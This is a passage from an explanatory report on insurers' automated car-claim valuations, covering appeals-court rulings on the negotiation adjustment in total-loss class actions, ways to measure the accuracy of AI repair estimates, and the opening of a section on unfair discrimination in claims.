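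In the Ninth Circuit's *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Ins. Co* (2025), the majority wrote that the policyholders "allege" that sales above the advertised price were excluded. Judge Evan Wallach pointed out in dissent that Progressive had acknowledged this in its own brief, along with the earlier exclusion of sales at the advertised price. Progressive defended the adjustment as reflecting the "common-sense reality" that many used cars sell for less than the advertised price. That supports having some adjustment, but it doesn't explain why the sample should leave out cars that sold for the advertised price or more.

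J.D. Power's representative gave a more direct explanation, testifying that the company would have assumed a matching price was either "invalid data" or an untypical negotiation. The worry about bad data is fair, because a dealer's system might copy the advertised price into the field for the final price, and a price above the advertised one might include a warranty. The company could check for these problems by comparing a sample of the records with the dealers' invoices, but the representative described an assumption, and no such check appears in the rulings. Excluding a sale because the buyer did not bargain is much harder to defend, since the exercise is meant to measure how much buyers bargain.

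Since the change in 2021, J.D. Power has instead removed records from "no-haggle" dealers, who do not negotiate. This makes more sense because Mitchell's software does not apply the adjustment to cars from dealers identified as no-haggle, so the sample at least contains the same kind of cars as those the insurer adjusts.

The policyholders in *Ambrosio* also alleged that the data included discounts that most buyers could not get, such as those for military personnel. These discounts lower the average final price, but they wouldn't help a civilian replacing a totalled car.

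The Sixth Circuit gives less detail about Audatex, whose adjustment State Farm used. Jessica Clippinger, the driver who brought that case, alleged that Audatex's data overestimated how many cars sell below the advertised price. State Farm's side said that Audatex regularly updated the percentage and did not apply it to no-haggle dealers, but the court noted some evidence that Audatex sometimes did apply it to them. For Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan, the report deducted 5% from the advertised prices of both the cheapest comparable vehicle ($790 off $15,800) and the most expensive (about $940 off $18,803).

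### Why the condition adjustment is different

Insurers have also been sued over the condition adjustment, which is based on the assumption that a car in everyday use is usually in worse shape than one a dealer has prepared for sale. If the comparable vehicles come from dealers, the insurer may therefore deduct a standard amount from their prices before it considers the condition of the totalled car.

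Policyholders challenged this deduction in Washington State in *Lara*. Their insurer, Liberty Mutual, also looked at the condition of each car before the accident. If the car had been in excellent condition, the insurer reversed the deduction and sometimes added money. Some drivers in the proposed group could therefore have lost nothing, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to let the group sue together.

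The negotiation adjustment is harder to correct for an individual car than the condition adjustment. An adjuster can check the totalled car's condition by inspecting it, but the inspection can't show how much the buyer of a different car bargained. In *Jama v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let policyholders sue together over the negotiation adjustment but not over the condition adjustment.

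### The argument for suing together

The negotiation adjustments lowered the valuation of Heather Schroeder's 2018 Toyota Corolla by $655, or about 4%. Few people would hire a lawyer and a valuation expert to recover that amount. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If the class seeks damages, federal rules require the judge to find that the issues its members share outweigh, or "predominate" over, the issues that differ between them.

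The policyholders' argument can be set out in steps:

1. The policy promises to pay the actual cash value of the car.
2. Apart from the negotiation adjustment, the insurer's report values each car correctly.
3. The adjustment lowers every valuation to which the insurer applies it.
4. The adjustment does not reflect what buyers really pay.
5. The insurer therefore underpaid everyone in the class by the amount of the adjustment.

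Nobody disputes that the policy promises actual cash value, and the classes generally include only people whose valuation the negotiation adjustment reduced. Whether the adjustment matches the market is in dispute, but the same sales data and expert testimony could settle that for every class member.

The insurers mainly attacked the assumption that the rest of each report is correct. They argued that the policy promises an amount, and that a report with one bad step can still reach or exceed that amount. Suppose the 6% adjustment in the earlier example should have been 2.4%. The insurer's $18,200 valuation should then have been $18,920, an apparent underpayment of $720. But if the report also missed an old accident that reduced the car's value by $900, the car was worth $18,020 and the insurer paid $180 too much. A jury would therefore have to look at each car to find out which drivers were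 underpaid.

Judge Julia Gibbons, dissenting in *Clippinger*, answered part of this. She argued that if another step in the valuation properly adds money, the insurer should have added it anyway, so an unjustified deduction still leaves the total too low. Her argument works when the other additions are correct, but not for the missed accident, where the driver has already gained from a separate mistake.

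State law then determines whether the insurer may use such a mistake in its defence. The Sixth Circuit had earlier allowed a class of Kentucky homeowners to sue State Farm for depreciating labour. Kentucky law treated any overestimate elsewhere in the claim as an error in the homeowner's favour, which the insurer could not take back. The court found no similar rule for cars in Tennessee.

Another weakness in the policyholders' argument is that they generally asked for the whole adjustment back, on the basis that any deduction for bargaining was wrong. If the true average discount is 2.4%, refunding all $1,200 would give the driver $480 too much. The Seventh Circuit observed that finding the adjustment biased, rather than finding that cars always sell at the advertised price, would complicate the case further, because J.D. Power calculates a separate adjustment for each kind of car and each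 area.

The insurers' argument is strong on what one driver must prove, but much weaker as a defence of the adjustment itself. If the other mistakes in the reports are as likely to help drivers as to hurt them, they will roughly cancel out over thousands of claims, while a deduction that is $720 too large will not. An insurer with 10,000 such claims would save $7.2 million, though the averages would not show which drivers it had underpaid. The underpayment would appear as a negative signed error (the average of each estimate minus its correct value).

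### How the appeals courts ruled

Federal appeals courts have mostly sided with insurers on whether policyholders can sue together. The table covers the main rulings since 2024 on the negotiation adjustment.

| Ruling | Insurer and state | Could policyholders sue as a class? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, *Jama*, August 2024 | State Farm, Washington | Yes | 2–1 |
| Third Circuit, *Drummond*, July 2025 | Progressive, Pennsylvania | No | 3–0 |
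| Seventh Circuit, *Schroeder*, July 2025 | Progressive, Indiana | No | 3–0 |
| Fourth Circuit, *Freeman*, August 2025 | Progressive, South Carolina | No | 2–1 |
| Ninth Circuit, *Ambrosio*, September 2025 | Progressive, Arizona | No | 2–1 |
| Sixth Circuit, *Clippinger*, April 2026 | State Farm, Tennessee | No | 10–7 |

The court decided *Jama* differently because Washington's insurance rules allow only certain deductions, and a deduction for bargaining is not one of them. If the deduction is illegal whatever its size, each driver's loss is the amount the insurer took off. State Farm did not contest on appeal that the deduction was unlawful, according to the policyholders' lawyers in *Brief in Opposition* (Trivett, Nealey and Hansen, 2025). Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, calling the majority's attempt to distinguish the case from *Lara* "singularly unpersuasive" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Appeals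 court partially overturns judgment in State Farm class action lawsuit*, 2024). The US Supreme Court declined to hear State Farm's appeal in June 2025.

Trial courts had often certified these classes, allowing the cases to proceed as class actions. A federal court in North Carolina did so in May 2025, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's *Property and Casualty Class Actions Quarterly Report 2025 Q2* (2025). Over the next four months, four appeals courts ruled against certification.

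The Third Circuit accepted that lowering Mitchell's figure always lowers the final payment, but said the question was whether the payment fell below the car's true value. The second estimate, from the NADA guide, could be high enough to offset the adjustment, and Progressive's expert had sworn that the guide's figure was often higher than Mitchell's. The Seventh Circuit reached the same result for Indiana, where the comparable vehicles might have been worth more than the totalled car in ways the other adjustments did not cover.

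In *Freeman*, the Fourth Circuit also held that Lynn Freeman had not shown any personal loss. Freeman still owed about $30,000 on the Equinox and had gap insurance, which covers the difference between a car's value and the remaining loan. A higher payment from Progressive would have gone towards the loan. Judge Nicole Berner dissented, arguing that Progressive would still have owed Freeman the money, even if Freeman had to pass it on to the gap insurer. Berner also thought the valuation argument suited a class action, since Freeman disputed only one deduction in Progressive's method.

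*Ambrosio* limited the effect of *Jama* within the Ninth Circuit. Arizona had no rule against the negotiation adjustment, so the majority said policyholders could not prove a breach just by showing that Progressive had used it. Progressive also produced evidence that at least two people in the proposed class had received more than their cars were worth according to other sources. The majority accepted that price guides such as Kelley Blue Book could be used for comparison.

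Judge Wallach objected that nothing showed Progressive had ever used those guides to settle claims under the Arizona policy. Wallach argued that an insurer that chooses one method should not escape responsibility by finding another that would have led to an even lower payment. The objection is persuasive if the guides measure a particular car's value poorly, and the policyholders' expert had called them "only a guide". But if a guide's value for a car is correct, the owner has received what the policy promised.

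### The Clippinger decision

The Sixth Circuit's case involved about 90,000 vehicles. State Farm had valued Clippinger's minivan at $14,490, and Clippinger accepted that amount but later sued. State Farm then demanded an appraisal under the policy. Its appraiser valued the van at $14,432, Clippinger's at $17,756.69 and a third, court-appointed appraiser at $18,476.13. Clippinger's appraiser and the court-appointed one agreed on $18,476, and State Farm paid more than $4,000 extra, including tax.

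A trial judge allowed the class action to go ahead, and a divided panel of three appeals judges agreed. The full court reheard the case and reversed the decision by 10 votes to 7. Judge Eric Murphy, writing for the majority, used the appraisals to show why each vehicle would need its own evidence. If a jury believed State Farm's appraiser, Clippinger had received $58 too much from the start, even with the negotiation adjustment.

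The same figures undermine the assumption that the rest of the report was right. The appraisal award was $3,986 above State Farm's original figure, but the negotiation adjustment had reduced the price of any comparable vehicle by at most about $940, so more than three-quarters of the difference must have come from something else. Murphy noted that a formula refunding only the adjustment would underpay other drivers in the same position.

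The trial judge had wanted to rerun each report without the adjustment and award the difference. The judge reasoned that State Farm could hardly object because it had relied on those reports itself. The majority held that this would violate a federal law that prevents court procedures from taking away a party's legal rights. Neither the policy nor Tennessee's rules bound State Farm to the Audatex report, so it had the right to present other evidence of each car's value or demand an appraisal.

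Gibbons and six other judges thought this gave the insurer too much freedom. Audatex had already considered each car's mileage, options and condition, and Clippinger accepted those parts of the calculation. They thought a jury could decide for everyone whether the adjustment was valid, and State Farm could bring evidence about individual cars when the court calculated damages. Gibbons also noted State Farm's concession that its position could block a class action even if the insurer had valued cars by throwing darts at a board.

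The dartboard example is extreme, but it shows a real gap. Under the majority's approach, the less consistent an insurer's method is, the more each claim will need its own evidence. A policyholder can still sue alone, but doing so will rarely be worth the cost.

Judge John Bush, who agreed with the majority, thought a class action would not fix this. Each class member might still have to prove their car's value to collect a few thousand dollars at most. If State Farm demanded appraisals for all 90,000 vehicles, the fees could reach tens of millions of dollars, and insurers might raise premiums to cover them. The trial judge, however, had considered mass appraisals speculative. Bush's argument also assumes that the court could not use a simpler calculation, but the two sides were disputing whether it could.

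### What remains undecided, and what insurers have paid

The appeals courts that ruled in 2025 and 2026 held that a class cannot recover damages by proving only that the negotiation adjustment is inaccurate, but none found that the adjustment is accurate. The Seventh Circuit went a little further and held that Progressive's Indiana policy permits the adjustment as long as the driver receives the car's actual cash value. In *Clippinger*, the majority said its answer would be the same "even if Clippinger were correct" about the adjustment.

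The court also did not decide whether policyholders could sue as a class for an order stopping the adjustment, without seeking damages. Such a case would avoid much of the argument about who was underpaid and would depend more on the sales data. The majority assumed that the accuracy of the adjustment was a question the whole class shared, and noted that ruling otherwise might also prevent that kind of case.

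Another question is whether drivers who accepted the insurer's offer can challenge it later. Murphy wondered how there could be a breach if both sides had agreed on the amount, but left the question open. Bush thought that accepting the money barred a claim. An Arkansas jury had already decided otherwise in June 2025, in *Chadwick v. State Farm*, a class action over the same Audatex adjustment. The jury found that State Farm had broken its contract with every class member and that class members could still dispute the valuation. It set damages as the difference between each report's valuation with and without the adjustment.

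Gibbons called *Chadwick* a "proof of concept" for the Tennessee case. It shows that a jury can hear such a claim and reach a verdict. It is weaker evidence that the formula measures each driver's loss, because the formula assumes the rest of the report is correct, an assumption the appeals courts rejected. *Chadwick* also settled before the court had worked out what each class member was owed. State Farm agreed in March 2026 to pay $15.6 million, according to Claims Journal, and the court gave the deal preliminary approval that month.

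Progressive had agreed to a larger settlement in 2024, of $48 million for a class of 93,000 New York drivers. That is about $516 each before lawyers' fees, close to the $549 that the adjustments took off Tanner's Chrysler. The amount does not show how large the adjustment should have been, because a settlement reflects the risk and cost of a trial as well as the strength of the claim.

The outcome now depends heavily on where a case is heard. The appeals courts covering New York, Arkansas, Colorado and Alabama have declined to review trial judges' decisions to allow similar classes, which let those cases continue but did not endorse the decisions. An Ohio state appeals court upheld a class against Progressive in July 2025. Elsewhere, policyholders have kept losing. Nine days before *Clippinger*, another court refused to certify a class against Progressive, though the ruling did not declare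 the adjustment lawful or unlawful, according to Insurance Business' *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss vehicle valuation method*.

Clippinger can still sue State Farm individually. Judge Bush would have ended that case too, because the appraisal has already led to a payment of more than four times the largest negotiation adjustment in the original report.

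## What it means for a loss estimate to be accurate, and what has been measured

The appeals courts could decide the total-loss cases without determining whether the valuations were accurate. Measuring accuracy means comparing each valuation with the correct value, which nobody knows for most claims.

In the earlier example of the cracked bumper, the software estimated the repair at $1,080. If an appraiser looking at the photographs would have written the same estimate, the software made no error compared with the appraiser. But the repair cost $1,445, so the estimate was $365, or about 25%, below the actual bill.

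### Four figures to check an estimate against

The easiest way to check a model's estimate is to compare it with an adjuster's or appraiser's, because insurers have many past estimates on file. But a model trained on those estimates reproduces the habits of the people who wrote them, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both make. If adjusters and appraisers always leave out the $250 sensor calibration, it will be missing from both estimates.

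Estimators also disagree with one another. *Fully Automated AI Collision Repair Estimating ‘Not There Yet’*, an account of a 2021 industry panel, mentions a contest at a Texas trade show in which 16 estimators wrote up the same job, replacing a quarter panel (the body panel over a rear wheel) on an ordinary car. Their 16 estimates all differed, ranging from 130 to 400 lines. Jason Verlen of CCC said that anyone asking whether the company's AI matches a human should say which of the 16 it ought to match. That's a fair reply, but it also means CCC can't cite agreement with humans as proof of accuracy. The contest is only an anecdote, and some estimators may have split the same work into more lines, so the total costs could have been much closer than the line counts.

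Agreement is even weaker evidence when the person has already seen the software's figure. Verlen recommended setting the confidence threshold high for new users, so that they would agree with virtually everything the AI wrote, and lowering it later. This may be a sensible way to introduce a tool, but the high acceptance rate in the first few months would come largely from the high threshold.

The final repair bill has a big advantage over photographs because it includes damage the shop could find only by taking the car apart. But it isn't a neutral measure of what the insurer owed, because it reflects what the shop and the insurer agreed on. The shop may have dropped a legitimate charge or been paid for an unnecessary one. If the insurer's labour rate is too low, the final bill may use the same rate. There is also no final bill for a car that is never repaired.

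The best standard for a repairable car is probably a teardown by an independent inspector who hasn't seen the estimate. This is slow and expensive, so an insurer could only do it for a sample of claims. Two inspectors may disagree, as the Texas estimators did, and a teardown can't always show whether the damage was there before the accident. (For houses, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* suggests comparing images from before and after the event.) If the inspector uses the same price list as the estimate, the comparison will also miss any error in the list.

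A total-loss valuation is most naturally compared with a market sale, but the wrecked car can no longer sell in its pre-accident condition, and the similar cars that do sell differ from it in condition and history. CCC Intelligent Solutions (2026) told Washington State's insurance regulator that it did about 120,000 valuations there in 2025, using 516,000 comparable vehicles, and that physically inspecting all of those vehicles would be "functionally impossible". This is a good objection to a rule requiring every car to be inspected, but checking accuracy needs only a random sample.

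Total-loss software can also be tested more cheaply. An insurer could use it to value several hundred undamaged cars that are about to be sold, without giving it the final prices, and then compare its valuations with those prices. The insurer would have to count every genuine sale, including those at or above the advertised price, or the test would repeat the main flaw in the data behind the negotiation adjustment.

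### Average error, signed error and the worst cases

Once an insurer has chosen a correct value, it can summarise a tool's errors in several ways. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring whether each was too high or too low:

mean absolute error = sum of |estimate − correct value| ÷ number of claims

The average signed error keeps the plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out:

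average signed error = sum of (estimate − correct value) ÷ number of claims

Suppose an insurer tests three tools on 1,000 claims that average $4,000, a realistic size for a car repair given that Collision Repair Mag reports an average total repair cost of $4,818 in 2025. Tool A's estimates are $320 too high on half the claims and $320 too low on the other half. Tool B's estimates are $320 too low on every claim. Tool C gets 990 claims exactly right but misses serious structural damage on the other ten, and its estimate for each of those is $32,000 too low.

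| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | $320 | $320 | $320 |
| Average signed error | $0 | −$320 | −$320 |
| Net effect on claimants | $0 | −$320,000 | −$320,000 |
| Average size of error in the worst 1% of claims | $320 | $320 | $32,000 |

All three tools are off by 8% on average, so a vendor could truthfully call any of them "92% accurate". But tool B costs claimants $320,000, while tool A costs them nothing overall. The signed error distinguishes A from B, but it is the same for B and C. Telling those two apart requires a measure of the worst cases, because tool C leaves ten owners each $32,000 short.

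Tool A also leaves 500 people short by a total of $160,000, and the overpayments to 500 others don't compensate them. A signed error near zero shows that the insurer isn't saving money through the tool, but the insurer may still have paid some claimants less than it owed them.

The deductible makes these errors a larger share of what the claimant is paid. On a $4,000 repair with a $1,000 deductible, the insurer owes $3,000, so an error of $320, or 8% of the repair cost, is almost 11% of the payment.

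*Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods For Vehicle Insurance Claims Size Prediction* (2023) tested models that predict the size of a claim from attributes of the vehicle, without photographs. A standard linear regression predicted less than $10,000 for every claim, although some exceeded $100,000. Models that combine many decision trees made some predictions above $10,000, but they also underestimated the large claims.

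Some of that is unavoidable. The models were trained to minimise the average squared error, and a model trained that way gives a middling figure when it can't tell a large claim from a small one. It will be too low on the claims that turn out largest and too high on the smallest, though its average signed error can still be close to zero. Photographs should help, because they show how badly the car is damaged, but an insurer would need to check its most expensive claims separately to find out whether they do.

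### Errors that never reach the insurer's records

Insurers don't know the correct value of most claims, and they learn about mistakes mainly when someone complains. An estimate that is too low leads to a repair supplement if a shop finds the missing damage while repairing the car. A claimant who takes the money and leaves the car unrepaired will probably never learn that the estimate was too low. When an estimate is too high, neither the claimant nor the shop has much reason to report it.

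Suppose that owners repair 60% of the cars in the example above, and that shops catch every underestimate on those cars. Tool A was too low on 500 claims, so 300 of them lead to repair supplements, worth $96,000 in total. Someone who saw only the supplements would conclude that tool A underpays, when its errors balance out. Tool B's underestimates lead to 600 supplements worth $192,000. The other 400 claimants, who don't repair their cars, are underpaid by a total of $128,000, and the insurer's files would not show it.

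The same pattern can spoil later training data. If a developer treats every claim without a repair supplement as correctly estimated, the next version of the model will be trained on those 400 low figures as if they were right. The pattern also gives an insurer a financial reason to prefer low first estimates, whether or not anyone intends it, because shops will correct many of them but the insurer keeps the savings on the rest.

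US regulators collect some data on automated claims, but it would not reveal these errors. Insurers file an annual statement on their treatment of customers, which first included questions about digital claim handling in 2023, according to NAIC (2024). Under the current version, NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026), insurers are asked to report certain car claims separately as digital, hybrid or non-digital, and to name the vendors behind their digital settlements. They are asked for the number of claims and how long those claims took, but not for the estimates or the amounts paid.

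Two of the definitions make accuracy particularly hard to judge. A digital claim is one the insurer handled without human intervention and the claimant accepted "without adjustment". If the claimant objects and an appraiser steps in, the claim becomes a hybrid, so the digital group contains only figures that nobody successfully challenged. And when an insurer reopens a paid claim to make a supplemental payment, it has to count the reopened claim as new, so the regulator can't match the first estimate with its correction.

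Insurers report how many claims they closed without payment because the amount was below the deductible. This count might give weak evidence of underpayment, since an estimate that is slightly too low can push a claim below the deductible. A high share of these closures among digital claims would be worth investigating, but it would not prove underpayment, because insurers tend to send small claims through automated systems.

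After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a large share of car and home claims end without payment, two US senators asked some of the biggest insurers for figures. David Bell, board chair of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, said the industry lacks consistent definitions for the ways a claim can close. *APCIA Says Claims Data Standards in Works to Better Combat Criticism* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the group is developing a standard template for data on closed claims.

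Such a template would be useful, since a claim below the deductible is very different from a refusal to pay. But the standard Bell described only sorts outcomes, so an insurer could follow it perfectly while underpaying every claim it settles. The data would be much more useful if it also included the first estimate, each repair supplement and the final payment, which insurers should already have on file.

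### What researchers have tested

Most academic work on car damage identifies the damage but doesn't estimate the repair cost. *CarDD* (2022) covers six types of external damage, chosen from the claims statistics of Ping An, a large Chinese insurer: dents, scratches, cracks, shattered glass, flat tyres and broken lamps. It doesn't include repair bills or hidden damage, such as a bent bracket behind the bumper. The alternatives that *CrashSplat* lists have similar gaps. One has just over 100 images, and another uses images of 3D car models with artificial damage. A model could get a perfect score on any of these datasets and still produce inaccurate loss estimates.

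The car-damage agent built by Hogale and colleagues writes claim letters that discuss costs. They rated 50 of the letters by hand, and the average score was 3.8 out of 5. They found that the most common fault was a generic repair cost, and that invented damage was less of a problem. The ratings measured the quality of the letters but did not compare the costs with real bills.

Valach, Diviš and Gruber (2026), in *From Wrecks to Wisdom*, looked beyond visible damage to study how much photographs of a wreck reveal about the mechanics of the crash, including the car's change in speed. They used cases from the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a US government programme, with about 15,200 for training, 1,150 for validation and another 1,150 for the final test. This could eventually help with hidden damage, because a car that stopped very suddenly is more likely to have a bent frame. It already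 shows that researchers can assemble data on thousands of crashes with both photographs and measurements from other sources. A similar dataset with teardown results and repair costs would be far more useful for judging estimates than another set of photographs with labelled dents.

### What repair supplements reveal about photo estimates

The most direct public evidence on photo estimates is old and comes from Mitchell, which sells estimating software. *Field Inspection vs Virtual Estimating Trends* (Sun, 2018) reviewed the company's data from 2013 to 2017. Repair supplements on photo estimates averaged more than 50% of the original estimate. That was nearly double the percentage for physical inspections, according to CollisionWeek's *Mitchell Third Quarter 2018 Industry Trends Report Examines Photo Estimating Trends* (2018).

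Insurers used photographs mostly for cheaper repairs, where the same missing part is a larger share of the total, so percentages make photo estimates look worse. A $600 repair supplement is 50% of a $1,200 estimate and 15% of a $4,000 one. Sun made the same point, noting that photo estimates compared more favourably when measured in dollars. *Empower Your Customers and Appraisers with Photo-Based Estimating* (Mandell, 2019), the company's advice to insurers, reinforced this difference in repair cost by recommending photographs mainly for drivable cars with predicted damage under $3,000. A fair comparison would need similar cars with similar damage, some estimated from photographs and some in person.

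The Mitchell review is also unclear about how often photo estimates needed a repair supplement, describing the rate as consistent with other methods in one passage and as higher in another. People wrote many of these estimates from pictures on a screen, so the data mostly concerns the limits of photographs and can't show whether later AI tools made the estimates better or worse.

The use of photographs or AI isn't necessarily the reason for a repair supplement. Modern cars have cameras and radar for features such as automatic braking, and a shop often has to recalibrate them after a repair. By late 2025, about 28.3% of appraisals for repairable cars included a calibration, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Claims and Repair Becoming More Complex* (2026). A shop may reasonably wait until it knows what the repair involves before adding the calibration, so the cost can first appear in a supplement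 even if an estimator inspected the car in person.

### What customer surveys can and can't detect

J.D. Power's claims surveys, some of the largest, measure customer satisfaction. For its 2026 study of car claims, the company surveyed 8,261 customers who had settled a claim in the previous nine months. Claims Journal's *JD Power* (2026) reports that overall satisfaction was unchanged at 700 out of 1,000. Satisfaction with total-loss claims fell 12 points, bringing the decline since 2023 to 46 points, while satisfaction with claims for repairable cars rose four points.

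The fall for total losses is consistent with the complaints about valuations, and fairness of the settlement is the second most important factor in the study, after trust. But an owner can be unhappy with an accurate valuation, for example because it doesn't cover the loan on the car. A more serious problem for using surveys to check accuracy is that a claimant who is underpaid by $320 and doesn't know it may give the insurer an excellent score, especially if the money arrived the next day.

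This affects how to read the favourable results for automation. J.D. Power's 2025 study of digital claims used 5,958 evaluations from car and home insurance customers (National Mortgage News, *Customer satisfaction high with all digital claims*) and found that satisfaction was much higher when customers managed the whole claim digitally (J.D. Power, *Fully Digital Claims Processing Drives High Customer Satisfaction*, 2025). Simple claims are easier to finish online, so their simplicity probably explains some of the difference. In the company's 2026 study of home claims, 49% of customers had submitted photographs for an estimate or payment, as Insurance Journal reports, but nobody has publicly measured how accurate that process is.

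### Vendors' accuracy figures

All the figures below come from vendors. The most informative recent one is in *How Mobile Estimating Changes Shop Operations* (Harris, 2026), a post by a director at CCC. Harris reports that the company's tool for body shops captures more than 81% of the estimate total and writes nearly 25 lines in under 80 seconds. Harris acknowledges that the remainder includes structural damage, sensor calibration and the carmaker's own repair procedures, and advises shops to hand the file to an experienced estimator after the teardown.

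The 81% is an average share of a total, so it can't be applied to individual cars. The tool might capture 81% of every estimate, or nearly all of the easy ones and half of the difficult ones. The figure also doesn't measure whether the tool added lines that the car did not need. Harris reports that shops using the highest AI permission settings write roughly 60% more AI-generated lines than shops on the basic defaults. Two shops with the same product can therefore get quite different estimates, and no single accuracy figure could describe both.

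Timothy Wieneke, who showed how prompts could halve or triple an estimate, also built a tool that produced estimates in about 30 seconds. Wieneke told Jergler that its accuracy was "about 90-95% on roofs" but did not explain what counted as accurate. The figure could be the share of line items that were right, or how close the total came to another estimate.

Some older accuracy claims concern an easier task, deciding whether a car is repairable. At the 2021 panel, Jimmy Spears of Tractable put its system in the "high 90s" on this task. Most cars are repairable, so a tool can do fairly well without looking at the photographs. J.D. Power's study found that 26% of car claims in 2026 were total losses, up from 16% four years earlier. With a 16% share, a program that called every car repairable would have been right 84% of the time. A result in the high 90s is a real improvement on that, but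 it is less impressive than it first sounds. A correct decision to repair a car also doesn't mean the repair estimate is right.

Spears also said that 40% of Tractable's initial estimates needed no further lines, a similar share needed a review of one or two, and the rest required a teardown. An estimate that needs no further lines could still have the wrong labour hours or include a part the car doesn't need.

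### The 2021 complaints, and what has changed

In 2021, several body shop owners told *Wired* that automated estimates were inaccurate and often missed damage that is hard to see, such as a misaligned frame. Shops then lost time haggling with insurers for more money, and some repairs were substandard. The Batch, an AI newsletter that summarised the article, also reported Tractable's claim that its system correctly estimated 25% of cases without human intervention.

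These complaints describe software that is now five years old, and they came from people who had a financial interest in higher estimates. Verlen said in 2021 that about 22% of repairable claims went through photo estimating, up from less than 1% three years before. Image models have become much better since 2021, and vendors have connected them to more information about each vehicle.

Better image models don't remove the original complaint, though, because a misaligned frame may not show in any photograph. More sensors have also made the hidden part of a repair more expensive. The delays that J.D. Power's Mark Garrett described in November 2026 have the same cause. Repairers have kept objecting. In a comment to Washington State's regulator, WICRA (2025) supported proposed rules that would let a claimant ask the insurer to inspect the damage in person when a photo-based estimate is in dispute.

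No public study has compared a commercial tool's estimates with independent teardowns of a random sample of damaged cars. None has measured such a tool's average signed error, or its errors on the most badly damaged cars. Nobody has published how much claimants lose when they take cash for an estimate that is too low. It is also unknown whether AI-written estimates are better or worse than those an appraiser would write for the same cars, so the evidence doesn't show that insurers should go back to human estimates. No public test has checked whether an AI-written scope of work for a house lists the right repairs. Insurers and vendors may have measured some of this privately.

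### How an insurer could find out

An insurer could answer most of these questions about its own claims. Before it adopts a tool, it should test the tool on claims that the developer did not use in training. All the photographs of one car need to be in either the training data or the test data, not both, or the model may recognise a car from its training data. Claims that are more recent than the training data and come from different shops and appraisers make a better test, because the tool will be used on new cars and with unfamiliar estimating habits. The insurer also needs to run the test with its own settings, because they can change the output considerably.

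Held-out claims with final repair bills are a reasonable start, but they leave out owners who took cash instead of repairing the car. The insurer can fill that gap by reinspecting a random sample of claims, including those handled by straight-through processing and those where the owner does not plan to repair the car. It would have to reinspect the cars soon after the estimate and pay for any teardown. The inspector should not see the tool's figure beforehand. A second inspector should independently repeat the inspection on some cars to show how much of the apparent error is ordinary disagreement between inspectors.

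Many insurers already reinspect estimates, but reinspections chosen by rule can't show how common mistakes are overall. A CCC product, for example, uses AI to pick out parts of repair shops' estimates for review according to each insurer's rules (CollisionWeek's *CCC Launches Intelligent Reinspection to Help Auto Insurers Review Collision Repair Estimates* (2024)). Such targeted reviews should find more mistakes per hour than random checks, but if the rules mainly target excessive charges, the reviewers will mainly find overpayments.

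To judge the software's accuracy, reviewers also have to check the estimate it produced before the shop revised it. The revised bumper estimate looks accurate only because the shop added the bracket and calibration that the software missed. CCC's review system lets an auditor select the original estimate or any of several later versions, according to CCC Intelligent Solutions' *Ad-hoc Estimate Review Reinspection* (2023), so at least some insurers can already compare them.

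The number of reinspections can be fairly modest. Suppose the errors on individual claims have a standard deviation of $800. With 400 random reinspections, the 95% margin of error for the average signed error is:

1.96 × $800 ÷ √400 ≈ $78

An average underpayment of $320 would be obvious. Detecting one of $50 would take about 1,000 reinspections, which an insurer with hundreds of thousands of claims a year can afford. Rare but severe errors like tool C's are harder to find, since 400 random claims would include only about four of them. The insurer should therefore check extra claims involving severe impacts or high repair costs, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

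It also needs to break the results down by type of vehicle and by region. Suppose a tool is $400 too low in a region with 20% of the claims and $100 too high everywhere else. The average signed error is zero, even though everyone in that region is underpaid. Each group needs enough reinspected cars for its result to be reliable. With only 25 reinspections in a region, the margin of error in the example above would be about $314, so an apparent underpayment of $200 could easily be due to chance. Comparing claimants by race or income uses the same arithmetic but needs data that insurers often don't hold.

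A tool that passes these tests can still become less accurate as cars, wages and repair methods change, which is known as drift. Random reinspections, perhaps a few dozen a month, would detect drift more reliably than the rate of repair supplements, which can change for other reasons. For instance, as insurers write off more damaged cars, some of the most complicated repairs disappear from the data, so supplements may become less common even though the tool hasn't improved.

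Vendor updates need a separate check, because a new version can change thousands of estimates at once. The insurer can keep several hundred reinspected claims that the vendor has never seen and run the old and new versions on all of them before switching. If the average estimate falls by $60, the reinspections will show whether the old version's estimates were too high or the new version's are too low. The insurer should repeat the test when it changes its own settings, and replace some of the claims each year to include new car models.

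## Unfair discrimination in claim amounts, delays and investigations

Random reinspections can show an insurer whether its estimates are right on average and in each region, but not whether some customers wait longer for their money, send in more paperwork or are investigated more often. Triage and fraud scores influence all three, so an insurer's estimates could be accurate while some people still get worse service because of where they live or, indirectly, because of their race.

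### Unfair discrimination, disparate impact and statistical bias

Insurers routinely treat customers differently, such as by charging a 19-year-old driver more than a 45-year-old because young drivers crash more often. Insurance law forbids only unfair discrimination, which means treating similar policyholders or risks differently without a permitted reason. In Illinois, for example, an insurer may not unfairly discriminate "between individuals or risks of the same class" because of race, colour, religion or national origin, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023).

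Disparate impact means that a policy produces worse results for a protected group, such as Black homeowners, whether or not anyone intended it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. To win, they have to show that a specific policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists. The defendant can argue that the policy has a legitimate business justification.

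Statistical bias means that the average signed error isn't zero. A tool that values every claim $320 too low is statistically biased, but it doesn't discriminate against anyone.

Insurers have fewer good reasons to treat people differently in claims than in pricing. A premium depends on a prediction about the customer, while the cost of replacing a bumper is the same whoever owns the car. A federal judge made a similar distinction in *PCI v. HUD* (2024), writing that claims processing and payment "do not involve actuarial decision-making". Fraud scores are a partial exception, because they predict something about the claimant or the claim.

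### Why a trade group objected to the word "bias"

The NAIC's model bulletin nearly stalled in December 2023 over the word "bias". Hilton (2023), in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’*, reports that the word still appeared in five places in the draft after regulators had removed it from the definitions. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, objected that by encouraging insurers to test their models for bias, the draft created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws".

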